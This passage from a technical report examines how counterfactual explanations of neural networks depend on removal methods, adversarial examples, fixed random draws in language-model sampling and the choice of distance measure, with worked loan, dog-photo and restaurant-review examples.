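These methods can give opposite answers about the same photograph. For example, a hypothetical network sorts photographs of dogs into "pet" and "stray". It adds 2 points for the outline of a person and 1 point for furniture, and subtracts 2 points for a sharp-edged patch of a single colour. It predicts "pet" if the total is at least 2. The photograph shows the owner in front of a sofa, so it scores 3.

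| Change to the photograph | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Pet |
| Black patch over the owner | −1 | Stray |
| Owner blurred, outline still visible | 3 | Pet |
| Generative model paints in more of the sofa | 1 | Stray |
| Generative model paints in another person | 3 | Pet |
| Black patch over the carpet, owner untouched | 1 | Stray |

If the factor is that a person is visible, the version with more sofa is the right test, and it shows that the prediction depends on the factor. The blurred version and the version with another person leave the prediction unchanged only because they still show a person. A generative model could easily put another person in the owner's place, since a dog at chest height is nearly always in somebody's arms. The black patch over the owner leads to the right conclusion, but the last row shows that it would lead to the same conclusion wherever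 it was. A tester who uses patches should therefore also cover an irrelevant region of the same size. If the prediction changes there too, the first result is no evidence about the owner.

Averaging can hide similar mistakes. Suppose the tester pastes in the region from ten other photographs, four of which show a person there. Those four score 3 and the other six score 1, so the average is 1.8, which falls on the "stray" side. But the prediction is still "pet" in the four cases with a person, where the factor isn't absent. The tester should discard those four and look at the other six.

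This example points to a difference between removing a feature and making a factor absent. For Covert and colleagues, removing a feature means withholding information about it, so the result must not depend on the removed value at all. They conclude that blurring doesn't fully remove features, because large objects such as mountains remain visible. They also describe removal as a simple form of counterfactual reasoning, but withholding information about a feature is different from making it absent. Suppose a bank's network accepts exactly those applicants who have a job, and 90% of applicants have one. If the tester replaces an employed applicant's entry with values drawn from other applicants, the network still accepts 90% of the time, so having a job seems to make little difference. If the tester changes the entry to "no job", the network rejects the applicant, which shows that the acceptance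 depended on the job.

LIME, a widely used explanation method, replaces each yes/no entry in a table with a value other than the original. Covert and colleagues count this as incomplete removal because the replacement depends on the original value. That dependence is an advantage in a test of Lewis's kind, where every comparison case has to lack the factor. They also argue that averaging over inputs that match the original on the other features is the only method consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That is a good reason to use this method to measure how much information a feature carries, but it doesn't make the method the right way to find out what would have happened without the feature.

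### How much blacked-out regions distort predictions

Jain and colleagues measured how misleading black patches can be. They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand categories, and compared two networks. They blacked out the squares for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, because it slides small filters across the whole image and needs a value at every position. They could leave the squares out for ViT-S, a vision transformer, because it cuts an image into squares and processes them as a set.

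When researchers blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which are reasonable descriptions of a pattern of black squares. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first, so the loss of important content can't explain the changes. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, most of ResNet-50's new predictions had little to do with the picture. The transformer they tested usually kept its original prediction, and when it changed, it tended to predict something related. For example, it predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug" for a picture of a flatworm, whereas ResNet-50 predicted "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling".

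The choice of colour mattered as well. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours in place of the removed regions and compared the regions it ranked most important. For ResNet-50, the rankings from different colours agreed barely more than random rankings would. They then covered the top-ranked regions to see how quickly the prediction changed, a common check on explanations. Covering randomly chosen regions changed ResNet-50's predictions about as quickly, so the check could not distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

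Training the convolutional network on images with half the squares missing removed much of the distortion. But training changes the weights, so a test on the retrained network does not establish what the original would have predicted. Leaving squares out of a transformer's input avoids this problem, because the tester can use the original network. However, withholding the owner's pixels does not produce a photograph without an owner. The dog is still in mid-air, and the network may be able to infer from its pose that somebody is holding it. These measurements come from networks of 2022 and earlier, so the size of the distortion may differ in newer ones. A tester can find out how large it is in a newer network by covering an irrelevant region of the same photograph.

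### When the closest case is an adversarial example

The tester can also start from a different prediction instead of a factor. If the search then admits every list of numbers, it often finds an *adversarial example*, an image that looks the same to a person but gets a different prediction. This happens because tiny changes to many numbers can add up to a large change in the network's scores. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, that the score for "dog" is 0.5 higher than the score for "toaster", and that raising or lowering any one of the 150,528 numbers by a full unit would shift this lead by only 0.001. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction favours "toaster" gives a total shift of $150{,}528 \times 0.001 / 255 \approx 0.59$. That is enough to change the prediction, although nobody could see the difference between the images.

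Such an image is also very close to the original by the $L_1$ distance, which adds up the changes and here equals $150{,}528/255 \approx 590$. If the owner fills a quarter of the photograph, and painting in the sofa changes each number there by 0.3 on average, the photograph without the owner is about 11,290 away, roughly 19 times as far. A distance that follows human perception would rank the two differently.

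The counterfactual that this search produces is true by Lewis's condition. If the input had been that list of numbers, the network would have predicted "toaster", and no closer case would have produced that prediction. Asher and colleagues accept that such a case can help explain the network's behaviour. The result matters to anyone who uses the network where others might try to cause wrong predictions. If the tester excludes adversarial examples from the start, the network will look more stable than it is.

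However, someone who asks why the network answered "dog" usually wants to hear about ears, fur or the owner. The adversarial example instead gives a long list of tiny changes. Asher and colleagues observe that counterfactuals of this kind may have almost no intuitive connection with the network's training examples. They conclude that such counterfactuals are typically poor explanations of the phenomenon the network is supposed to model.

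Both views can be right, because the adversarial example is good evidence about the network but almost no evidence about dogs. It is a mistake to exclude adversarial examples and then claim that tiny changes do not affect the network.

Starting from a factor does not always avoid the problem. Suppose the tester counts the owner as absent whenever a second network, a person detector, detects nobody in the picture. The closest case that fits this definition may be an adversarial example for the detector, where the owner is still in plain view but the detector misses them. The tester then wrongly concludes that the prediction doesn't depend on the owner.

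To exclude such cases, the tester needs a workable definition of a realistic input. Asher and colleagues adapt a definition from earlier research that accepts a new case only if a path of cases that all get the same prediction connects it to a real example that the network classifies correctly. The tester could instead require the new case to lie near real examples of the new category. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, used this idea to sort the results of a search. In their networks, an encoder turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a final layer classifies the embedding. The search started from the embedding of a real input, moved step by step towards the second most likely category, and stopped when the prediction changed or it reached a step limit. They counted a change as "supported" if the search ended close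 enough to real examples of the new category.

The results varied widely between networks that were almost equally accurate. On images of handwritten digits, two encoders gave accuracies within about one percentage point of each other, but the search changed the prediction 65 percentage points more often with one than with the other. Part of this gap may arise because the search could move the same maximum distance in both networks, and that distance may be large relative to one network's embeddings and small relative to the other's. This difference in scale can't explain the results of a second experiment, in which Gemou and colleagues kept the encoder and retrained only the final layer from different random starting weights. Accuracy barely changed, but the share of inputs whose prediction the search could change still varied substantially. A counterfactual that is true of one network may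 therefore be false of a retrained version that is about as accurate.

These cases are embeddings, and the embedding where a search ends may not correspond to any image. Gemou and colleagues show the nearest real image to help readers interpret the result, but warn that this image is not the counterfactual. Closeness to real embeddings is evidence that a case is realistic, but finding out what would have happened with a different photograph still requires an actual photograph.

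### Rewriting a sentence

Jain and colleagues remark that removing words from a sentence is easier than removing objects from an image. It is certainly easy to delete the word "lobster" from the review, but what remains is "Excellent and decor, but rude waiter", which is the textual equivalent of a photograph with a hole in it. A network may respond to the broken grammar rather than to the missing food. To avoid this, the tester can rewrite the sentence, and then has to choose between leaving the food out and criticizing it. Abraham and colleagues illustrate their dataset with these versions and star ratings:

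| Change | Review | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Food criticized | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Food not mentioned | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Service praised | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
| Service not mentioned | Excellent lobster and decor. | 5 |

Suppose a network gives exactly these ratings and recommends a restaurant if the review gets at least 3 stars. It still recommends the restaurant if the tester deletes the praise for the food, but not if the tester turns the praise into criticism. Both versions lack the praise, so if they count as equally close to the original review, the recommendation might have changed without the praise, but it is not true that it would have. The tester can get a clear answer about what the recommendation depends on by stating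 the factor more precisely. It depends on the review not criticizing the food, but not on the review mentioning the food.

The distance also has to suit the factor. If we count changed words, "Terrible lobster and decor, but rude waiter" is closer to the original than either rewritten version, because only the first word is different. But it criticizes the decor as well as the lobster, so it changes two factors at once.

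Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB, the Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark, from 2,299 real restaurant reviews on OpenTable. They paid people to rewrite the reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five people then judged how each text treated each aspect, and five people gave each text an overall rating from 1 to 5 stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority of the judges agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. Many edits needed large changes to the wording, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to the number of changed factors.

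With these pairs, a tester can directly measure a network's response to an aspect by subtracting its output for one version from its output for the other. Abraham and colleagues did this for BERT, a language model they had trained further to predict the star ratings. Removing praise for the food lowered BERT's rating by 0.82 stars on average, and replacing it with criticism lowered it by 1.90. The human ratings fell by 1.02 and 1.84 stars. So the two ways of making praise absent have very different effects on a real network, as they did in the invented example. For service, the difference between praise and criticism was 1.42 stars for BERT and 0.98 for people. These are averages, so the tester has to look at an individual pair to find out whether a particular rating depended on a particular aspect.

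The pairs can also be used to test how well observed inputs substitute for rewritten ones. As a simple baseline, Abraham and colleagues replaced the rewritten version with another real review that had the desired combination of aspects. For the lobster review with the food criticized, this could be a review of a different restaurant with bad soup, a pretty dining room and slow service. They compared the resulting estimates with the effects they had measured on the rewritten pairs. The baseline did better than almost all of the explanation methods they tested, including several that use the network's internal activations. So real reviews can give useful estimates even though they differ from the originals in many irrelevant details. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses both rewritten reviews and matched real ones in its training pairs.

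Rewriting texts by hand is expensive, and *MCCE* (2024) reports that its authors knew of only one dataset with human-verified counterfactual texts, CEBaB. The rewritten texts also depend on what the writers could imagine. They wrote what a diner might have written after a worse meal, but a real diner who was served terrible lobster might not have praised the decor. The pairs of original and rewritten texts are therefore better evidence about how a network responds to a change in one aspect of a text than about what the same diner would have written.

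### Holding the random draws fixed

A classifier such as BERT always gives the same output for the same text, but chatbots usually don't. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible token, and a separate procedure, the *sampler*, picks one at random. If a tester changes the prompt and gets a different answer, the difference may be due to random sampling alone.

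Suppose a model reads the lobster review and answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether to recommend the restaurant. The probability of "yes" is 0.6 with the original review and 0.7 when the review is changed to make the waiter friendly. If the tester runs the model once on each version, the two answers differ with probability $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.46$. But two runs on the original review differ with probability 0.48. A single pair of answers therefore provides almost no evidence of how the waiter's friendliness affects the model's answer.

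For one-word answers, the tester can compare the probabilities directly instead of sampling. That doesn't work for longer texts, because there are too many possible texts to list. Comparing probabilities also doesn't show what this particular answer would have been with a different prompt. To find out, the tester has to keep the random draws the same and change only the prompt, just as the coin has to land the same way in the earlier example of the declined bet.

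The *Gumbel-max trick* separates the random draws from the network's probabilities. For each possible token $t$, the sampler draws a random number $u_t$ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_t$ and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_t\,(\log p_t + u_t)$$

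This picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires. Suppose the draws for the original review were 0.2 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". The tester keeps them and changes the review:

| Review | Probability of "yes" | Total for "yes" | Total for "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | −0.31 | −0.42 | Yes |
| Friendly waiter | 0.7 | −0.16 | −0.70 | Yes |
| Terrible lobster | 0.3 | −1.00 | 0.14 | No |

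With these draws, the answer depends on the lobster not being terrible but not on the waiter being rude. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.7 come from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024), which uses them to explain a property called *counterfactual stability*. If a change raises the chosen token's probability by at least as large a factor as another token's, the sampler does not switch to that other token. So if the waiter becomes friendly, a "yes" never turns into a "no". Some answers still change from "no" to "yes", but across all possible draws the two answers now differ only 10% of the time.

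Setting the same random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws, does not always give each token the same draw as before. Chatzi and colleagues point out that if the tester changes a word in the middle of an output and lets the model continue from there, the sequence restarts and the draws no longer line up with the original tokens. Their method records the state of the random number generator at every token and restores it at the same position. In one demonstration, a model wrote a story about a sea captain called Lyra, and they changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. The story diverged after a few words with new draws and stayed the same for longer with the original ones, but even with the original draws, the ending changed from the captain losing everything to her being reunited with a lost love. Since the draws were the same, the name change must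 have caused that difference.

Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. They had a model invent 114 people with an age, sex, occupation, income and other details, then changed each person's sex and regenerated what followed with the same random draws. Changing men to women left most of their incomes the same or lower, and changing women to men left most of theirs the same or higher. The original men and women had identical median incomes, so comparing the medians would not have revealed this.

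Fixed draws also reduce the number of samples needed to estimate an average difference. In the example with the waiter, the difference between the two answers (counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0) has a variance of 0.45 with separate draws and 0.09 with shared ones, so the tester needs a fifth as many pairs for the same precision. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, applied this idea to comparisons between different models. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, sharing the draws gave the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. They also showed that when a judge picks the better of two answers, sharing the draws can change the ranking of three or more models, however many samples the evaluator takes.

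Often nobody has recorded the draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer them from the text. Many draws could have produced the same text, so their algorithm samples from these according to how likely they are. It first draws a total for the token that appeared, then draws a lower total for every other token, and finally subtracts each token's log probability to recover the random numbers. In the lobster example, suppose we know only that the model answered "yes" to the original review. If the review had called the lobster terrible, half of the draws that fit this answer would still give "yes" and half would give "no", so we can say only that the answer might have been different. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of students' writing, uses the recovered draws to adjust how closely the new text resembles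 the original.

Ravfogel and colleagues used their algorithm to check whether changes to a model have side effects. For example, they edited a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. They then inferred the random draws behind 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences and regenerated the continuations with the edited model, using the same draws. A perfectly targeted edit would not have changed these texts, but they changed by about 10 to 15% on a measure of how many text edits separate two versions. Other ways of changing a model had larger side effects.

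All these results depend on how the sampler uses its random draws, because two samplers can give different counterfactuals for the same network and the same probabilities. Suppose a model can answer "yes", "unsure" or "no", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A simple sampler lays these end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point. The point 0.55 falls in the second stretch, so the answer is "unsure". If the tester changes the prompt and the probabilities become 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, the same point falls in the first stretch and the answer becomes "yes". With the Gumbel-max trick, an answer of "unsure" would have stayed the same, because its probability grew by the largest factor.

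Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the network's probabilities are not enough to determine which sampler to assume. They defend the Gumbel version partly because it has long been used in models of human choice, which is weak evidence about a computer program. A better reason is that the default sampler in PyTorch, a software library that many language models run on, works this way, according to Corvelo Benz and colleagues. A tester who controls the software can look up the sampler instead of assuming one, and can save its random draws along with the text.

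## Choosing the distance between cases

When a factor can be absent in several ways, the verdict depends on which of the resulting cases are closest, and therefore on how distance is measured. In the examples so far, distance was mostly measured by counting changed features or adding up changes in pounds, but testers can choose from many other measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists separate options for tables, graphs, images and time series, and warns that the choice significantly affects the results.

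### What each distance treats as a small change

Let $x$ be the actual case and $y$ another case, each with $n$ features. The simplest distance counts the features that differ:

$$d_0(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_k\neq y_k]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[x_k\neq y_k]$ is 1 if the cases differ in feature $k$ and 0 if they don't. A change is small under this distance if it affects few features, however much it alters them. Raising an income by £1 and raising it by £1 million both count as 1.

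The $L_1$ distance, as before, adds up the sizes of the changes. The Euclidean or $L_2$ distance is the length of the straight line between the two cases:

$$d_2(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{k}(x_k-y_k)^2}$$

The Euclidean distance squares each change, so several small changes give a shorter distance than one big change with the same total. Suppose a couple earn 40 and 30 (in thousands of pounds), and the factor is a joint income under 80. To lack the factor, they need another 10 between them. Under $L_1$, every way of dividing the 10 gives the same distance. Under the Euclidean distance, the only closest case is 5 more for each partner, at a distance of about 7.1. If the network approves a couple only when one partner earns at least 50, it refuses this case, so the couple's joint income made no difference. Under $L_1$, the closest cases include incomes of 50 and 30, which the network approves, so it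 might have approved the couple if their joint income had been at least 80.

Both distances depend on the units. A year of employment counts as 1 if the table records years and as 12 if it records months. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation*, a measure of how much the feature usually varies. If $X_{jk}$ is the value of feature $k$ for person $j$ in the dataset, then

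$$\mathrm{MAD}_k=\mathrm{median}_j\,\bigl|X_{jk}-\mathrm{median}_l\,X_{lk}\bigr| \qquad\qquad d_{\mathrm{MAD}}(x,y)=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-y_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

For example, if five applicants have worked for 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 3 years, the median is 1. They differ from it by 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 2, and the median of these differences is 0.5. An extra year therefore counts as 1/0.5 = 2. Replacing the 3 with 40 would not change this, so one unusual applicant has little influence. A change is small under this distance if it is small compared with the usual differences between people.

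Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for the closest case with an average predicted grade. These are the results for two of the three white students:

| Distance | Student A: grade average, exam score | Student B: grade average, exam score |
|---|---|---|
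| (Actual values) | 3.7, 48.0 | 2.7, 18.3 |
| Squared Euclidean | −1.6, 45.9 | 8.4, 20.6 |
| Squared Euclidean, adjusted for spread | 3.5, 33.1 | 2.9, 34.1 |
| $L_1$ divided by MAD | 3.7, 32.4 | 2.7, 34.9 |

The first search produced two students with impossible grade averages, since these usually run from 0 to 4. It treated a change of one grade point as equal to a change of one exam point, although exam scores vary far more. Both adjustments for spread fixed this, and the last one did not change the grade average at all. This is typical of $L_1$ distances, which tend to put the whole change into a few features. Wachter and colleagues prefer them partly because people find such changes easier to understand.

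Dividing by the MAD fails for some yes/no features. If 90% of applicants have a job, that feature's MAD is 0, so the formula divides by zero. The tester then has to pick a substitute value, which determines how much losing a job adds to the distance.

The distance that the statistician John Gower proposed in 1971 avoids this problem and handles numbers and categories together:

$$d_G(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \delta_k(x,y)$$

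For a numerical feature, $\delta_k$ is $|x_k-y_k|$ divided by the feature's range, its largest value minus its smallest. For a categorical feature, $\delta_k$ is 1 if the values differ and 0 if they don't. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Gower's distance thus treats a change of category as equal to moving a number across its whole range, which is often hard to justify. It is also sensitive to extreme values, since one applicant with 40 years of employment can widen the range so much that a one-year difference between other applicants adds very little to the distance.

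Unlike these formulas, the *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of features that rise and fall together. The distance between cases $x$ and $y$ is $\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}S^{-1}(x-y)}$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If taller people in the data are usually heavier, gaining height and weight together counts as a smaller change than gaining the same height and losing the same amount of weight.

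### A loan decision that reverses

Suppose a network approves a loan when the applicant's income in thousands of pounds plus 20 times their years of employment is at least 100. An applicant with an income of 60 and one year of employment, written (60, 1), scores 80, so the network refuses the loan. The factor is "income under 70 and under 2 years employed". Would the network have approved the loan without this factor?

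The applicant would lack the factor if they had an income of 70 or more, two or more years of employment, or both. The two candidates for the closest case are (70, 1) and (60, 2). In raw units, (70, 1) is at distance 10 and (60, 2) is at distance 1, so (60, 2) is the closest case. It scores 100 and the network approves it, so the counterfactual is true.

Now suppose the median absolute deviations are 25 for income and 0.5 for employment. Then (70, 1) is at distance $10/25=0.4$ and (60, 2) is at distance $1/0.5=2$. The closest case is (70, 1), which the network scores at 90 and refuses, so the same counterfactual is false.

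Changing the units can also cause this reversal, even with the same formula. If the table records employment in months, the raw distances are 10 for the higher income and 12 for the extra year, and the counterfactual is false again. The choice of units should not affect the explanation of why a network refused a loan, so raw units are a poor choice unless all the features share a meaningful unit.

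In this example, each distance sets an exchange rate between employment and income. A year of employment counts the same as £1,000 of income in raw units, and the same as £50,000 with the deviations above. An extra £10,000 of income would also remove the factor, so the counterfactual is true if the rate is below £10,000 for a year of employment and false if it is above. At exactly £10,000, the two cases tie.

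The choice of distance can also change the advice an applicant receives. In raw units, the closest application that the network approves has one more year of employment. When differences are scaled by the deviations above, the closest approved application instead has £20,000 more income, at a distance of 0.8.

### Distances for images and texts

Distances over raw pixels can disagree badly with human eyes. Making every number in the photograph of the dog 0.1 higher would only brighten it, but the $L_1$ distance would be about 15,050, compared with about 11,290 for painting the sofa over the owner. Testers therefore often compare images or texts through a second network, which turns each input into an embedding $e(x)$. They can take the Euclidean distance between the embeddings, or the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them:

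$$d_e(x,y)=\|e(x)-e(y)\|_2 \qquad\qquad d_{\cos}(x,y)=1-\frac{e(x)\cdot e(y)}{\|e(x)\|_2\,\|e(y)\|_2}$$

A change is small under these distances if it makes little difference to the second network. For images, a common choice is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares a trained vision network's activations for the two images and agrees better with people's judgments of similarity than pixel distances do. An older measure, SSIM (the Structural Similarity Index Measure), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches without using a network. One minus the SSIM score serves as a distance.

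In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) used four of these distances to compare ways of altering medical images. They tried to change a classifier's predictions for 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that it had labelled healthy or benign. Their method finds the most similar diseased image, identifies the pixels that led the classifier to label it diseased, and gradually shifts a patch of the healthy image towards those pixel values. They compared this method with two generative models, which produce a new image. They counted an attempt as successful if the prediction changed and the new image lay within a given distance of the original.

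The better version of the new method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 or an SSIM distance of 0.2. It succeeded on 67% of the skin images within an LPIPS distance of 0.48 or an SSIM distance of 0.21. One of the generative models changed the prediction for most of the brain scans, but none of its images fell within the largest threshold under $L_1$ or $L_2$. On the skin images, both generative models succeeded more often than the new method when the threshold was high enough. So the ranking of the methods depends on the threshold as well as the distance measure.

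A distance of 0.25 needs a scale to be meaningful. Kelly and colleagues sensibly set one by measuring the distances between all pairs of images in the dataset and using the 99th percentile as the largest threshold. This makes the generative model's failure on the brain scans easy to interpret, because its images were further from the originals than nearly any two different scans are from each other. But nearly any two scans in the dataset would also count as close at that threshold, so success near the top of the range doesn't show that an altered image resembles the original.

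They had a good reason to choose $L_2$ over LPIPS for the search. LPIPS relies on a second black box, which might introduce its own quirks into the explanation. Their reason for choosing $L_2$ over the other transparent distances, that it performed slightly better, is weaker, because a distance can improve the method's performance without being a better measure of similarity.

A tester could avoid the second network by taking the embedding from the network under test, but this would bias the verdict of a counterfactual test. The closest cases would be the ones that the network treats most like the actual case, so they would usually get the same prediction. In an extreme version, we could measure the distance between two loan applications by the difference between their scores. The application (80, 0) lacks the factor but scores 80, the same as the actual one, so it is at distance zero. The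 network refuses it, and we would conclude that the factor made no difference. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a chosen distance may not match the measure of similarity that the explained model uses internally. That might seem a reason to use the model's own embedding, but in a counterfactual test the distance has to come from something other than the network's own treatment of the cases.

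### Asking people which changes are small

One could also choose the distance that agrees with people's judgments. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual measures predict how people rate counterfactual explanations. They trained classifiers to predict whether a mushroom is edible, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease, and generated altered inputs that changed the prediction. 167 people rated 85 of these explanations for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and overall satisfaction. Each explanation got about 24 sets of ratings.

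The researchers compared the ratings with seven measures, including the number of changed features, the $L_1$ distance from the original and the average distance to the five nearest training examples. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. The trust score compares the altered input's distance from real examples of its new category with its distance from examples of other categories. The other six measures, including both measures of how much the input had changed, had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

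The pattern also varied by task. For mushrooms, several measures of change correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive and involved other measures. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Liedeker and colleagues read the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a negative correlation would normally mean that larger changes got better ratings. The researchers' reading is right only if they reversed the scale before the analysis.

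Combining the measures hardly helped. The researchers tried all 127 combinations in several kinds of statistical model, and most predicted the ratings of new explanations worse than guessing the average rating. With only 25 or 30 explanations per task, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships (correlations of about 0.5 or more), so weaker ones may exist. All the explanations also came from one algorithm, which favours small changes. If the algorithm rarely produced large changes, the researchers could learn little about how much people dislike them.

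These results are a good reason not to treat a small distance as proof of a good explanation, but they are much less useful for choosing which distance to use in a test. The participants judged whether an explanation was clear and satisfying, and a true counterfactual can be both unclear and unsatisfying. To choose a distance based on people's judgments, we would need an experiment in which they compare two altered applications and say which is more like the original.

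### What a better distance cannot provide

Some shortcomings remain whichever distance the tester chooses. Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties that one might want in a method that generates counterfactual explanations. They prove that seven sets of these properties are inconsistent, meaning that no method can have every property in the set for all classifiers and inputs. Two of these results directly concern methods that look for the nearest input with a different prediction.

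No method can always return an answer, mention only values the actual input lacks, and be reliable in the strong sense that every input with those values gets a different prediction from the original one. The classifier with three yes/no features shows why. It outputs 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or when $x_3$ is 1. The only values that the input (1,1,0) lacks are $x_1=0$, $x_2=0$ and $x_3=1$. An answer that includes $x_3=1$ leaves the output at 1, and an answer that omits it is unreliable because some inputs with the answer's values also have $x_3=1$ and still get the output 1.

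The second result is that the method may be unable to explain a prediction if it must give the same explanation to everyone who receives that prediction, again using only values that their inputs lack. Among the inputs to this classifier that get the output 1, every feature takes both of its values. No value is missing from all of these inputs, so the method would have no explanation to give.

Amgoud and Cooper show that methods based on distance always return an answer that mentions only new values and changes the prediction if the rest of the input stays the same. None of these methods can also guarantee the strong kind of reliability or the same explanation for everyone with the same prediction. Replacing one distance with another, even a more sophisticated one, changes which input the method returns but adds neither guarantee.

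Their model of Lewis's theory is looser than the one in this report because it treats any change that alters the prediction and stays below a distance threshold as a "Lewisian" counterfactual. In the loan example with deviations of 25 and 0.5, a threshold of 2.5 would admit (60, 2), which the network approves, even though the closest case without the factor is (70, 1), which the network refuses. Meeting the threshold shows that the network approves some nearby case, but Lewis's condition depends on what happens in the closest cases.

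A distance also doesn't show whether real examples lie near the case it selects. Gemou and colleagues, in their study of searches among embeddings, separated two quantities that affect such a search. The first is the distance to the decision boundary. If $g(z)$ is the gap between the two highest output scores at the embedding $z$, and $\nabla g(z)$ is its gradient (how fast the gap changes as each number in $z$ changes), then approximately

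$$d_{\mathrm{bd}}(z)\approx\frac{|g(z)|}{\|\nabla g(z)\|_2}$$

The loan network has only one score, so we can use its shortfall of 20 points as the gap. In raw units the gradient is (1, 20), with length 20.02, so the boundary is about 1.0 away. After we divide the features by their deviations, the gradient is (25, 10), with length 26.9, and the boundary is 0.74 away. The applicant's distance from approval therefore depends on the scaling.

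The second quantity is *local data support*, which they measured as the distance from $z$ to the 20th nearest real example of the category the search is moving towards. They tested both quantities on eight encoders and five datasets, including chest X-rays, film reviews and handwritten digits. The distance to the boundary was a much better predictor of the search's success than the network's accuracy was, and adding local data support improved the predictions further. Changing the number of neighbours from 20 to 5, 10 or 50 made little difference.

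The first finding almost follows from the set-up, because a search with a fixed maximum distance can't reach a boundary beyond that distance. The contribution of data support is harder to interpret. The search didn't use the real examples in the main experiments, so they can't have helped it. The number of examples near a starting point probably reflects something about how the boundaries lie there that the simple formula for $d_{\mathrm{bd}}$ doesn't capture.

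When only the final layer was retrained, the success rate varied by 6 to 59 percentage points across the retrained versions, depending on the encoder and dataset. These versions used the same embeddings and distance, so the choice of distance can't explain the variation.

Some search methods build data support into the distance. They measure the length of a path between cases and count steps through regions with few real examples as longer. This steers the search away from strange inputs, but it can hide what a network predicts for unusual people, who may have the best reason to ask for an explanation. Reporting distance and data support separately avoids this problem.

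### Is similarity too vague to test with?

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* raises two objections to the whole approach. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that similarity between possible worlds is inherently vague. There are many ways to order worlds by similarity, and different orderings can give contradictory verdicts on the same counterfactual. They also argue that choosing an ordering involves value judgments, because people see the world from different standpoints and none of these is a neutral basis for deciding which possible worlds are most like ours. They accept that people can sometimes agree on an ordering for natural features, but their main concern is race and gender.

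One of Kasirzadeh and Smart's examples is Nora, a Latina woman whose mortgage application an algorithm rejects. To judge whether it would have accepted her if she had not been Latina, we need to know what Nora would be like if she were not Latina but otherwise the same. Imagining her this way treats race as a separate attribute that we could change without changing the rest of her life. They argue that this fits only a biological view of race, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

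The loan example supports the first objection, since the same sentence was true under one distance and false under another. Weights can also hide a value judgment. Suppose a bank searches for the closest application that its network would accept, and gives race a very high weight because nobody can change it. The search will then almost always find some other change first, so the bank won't have to report that changing race alone would have been enough. The high weight is reasonable for advising applicants but not for finding discrimination.

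A defender of Lewis can reply that context settles which similarities matter. We understand the sentences about Caesar in Korea because we can tell whether the speaker has his character or his weapons in mind, and a tester's purpose can play the same role. Sometimes it even determines a formula. Wachter and colleagues mention people who want to check their data for mistakes. For them, a close case is one that a likely recording error would have turned into the actual one. If errors in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and allows occasional large errors, the probability of a set of errors is proportional to

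$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k \frac{|x_k-y_k|}{b_k}\Bigr)$$

where $b_k$ is the typical size of an error in feature $k$. The likeliest set of errors is the one with the smallest sum, so the right distance is $L_1$ with each change divided by $b_k$. We can estimate $b_k$ by checking a sample of records against the original documents.

An applicant who wants to reapply needs a distance that reflects the effort and waiting time each change would require. An auditor who wants to know whether the network uses the postcode should change only the postcode, and so hardly needs a distance.

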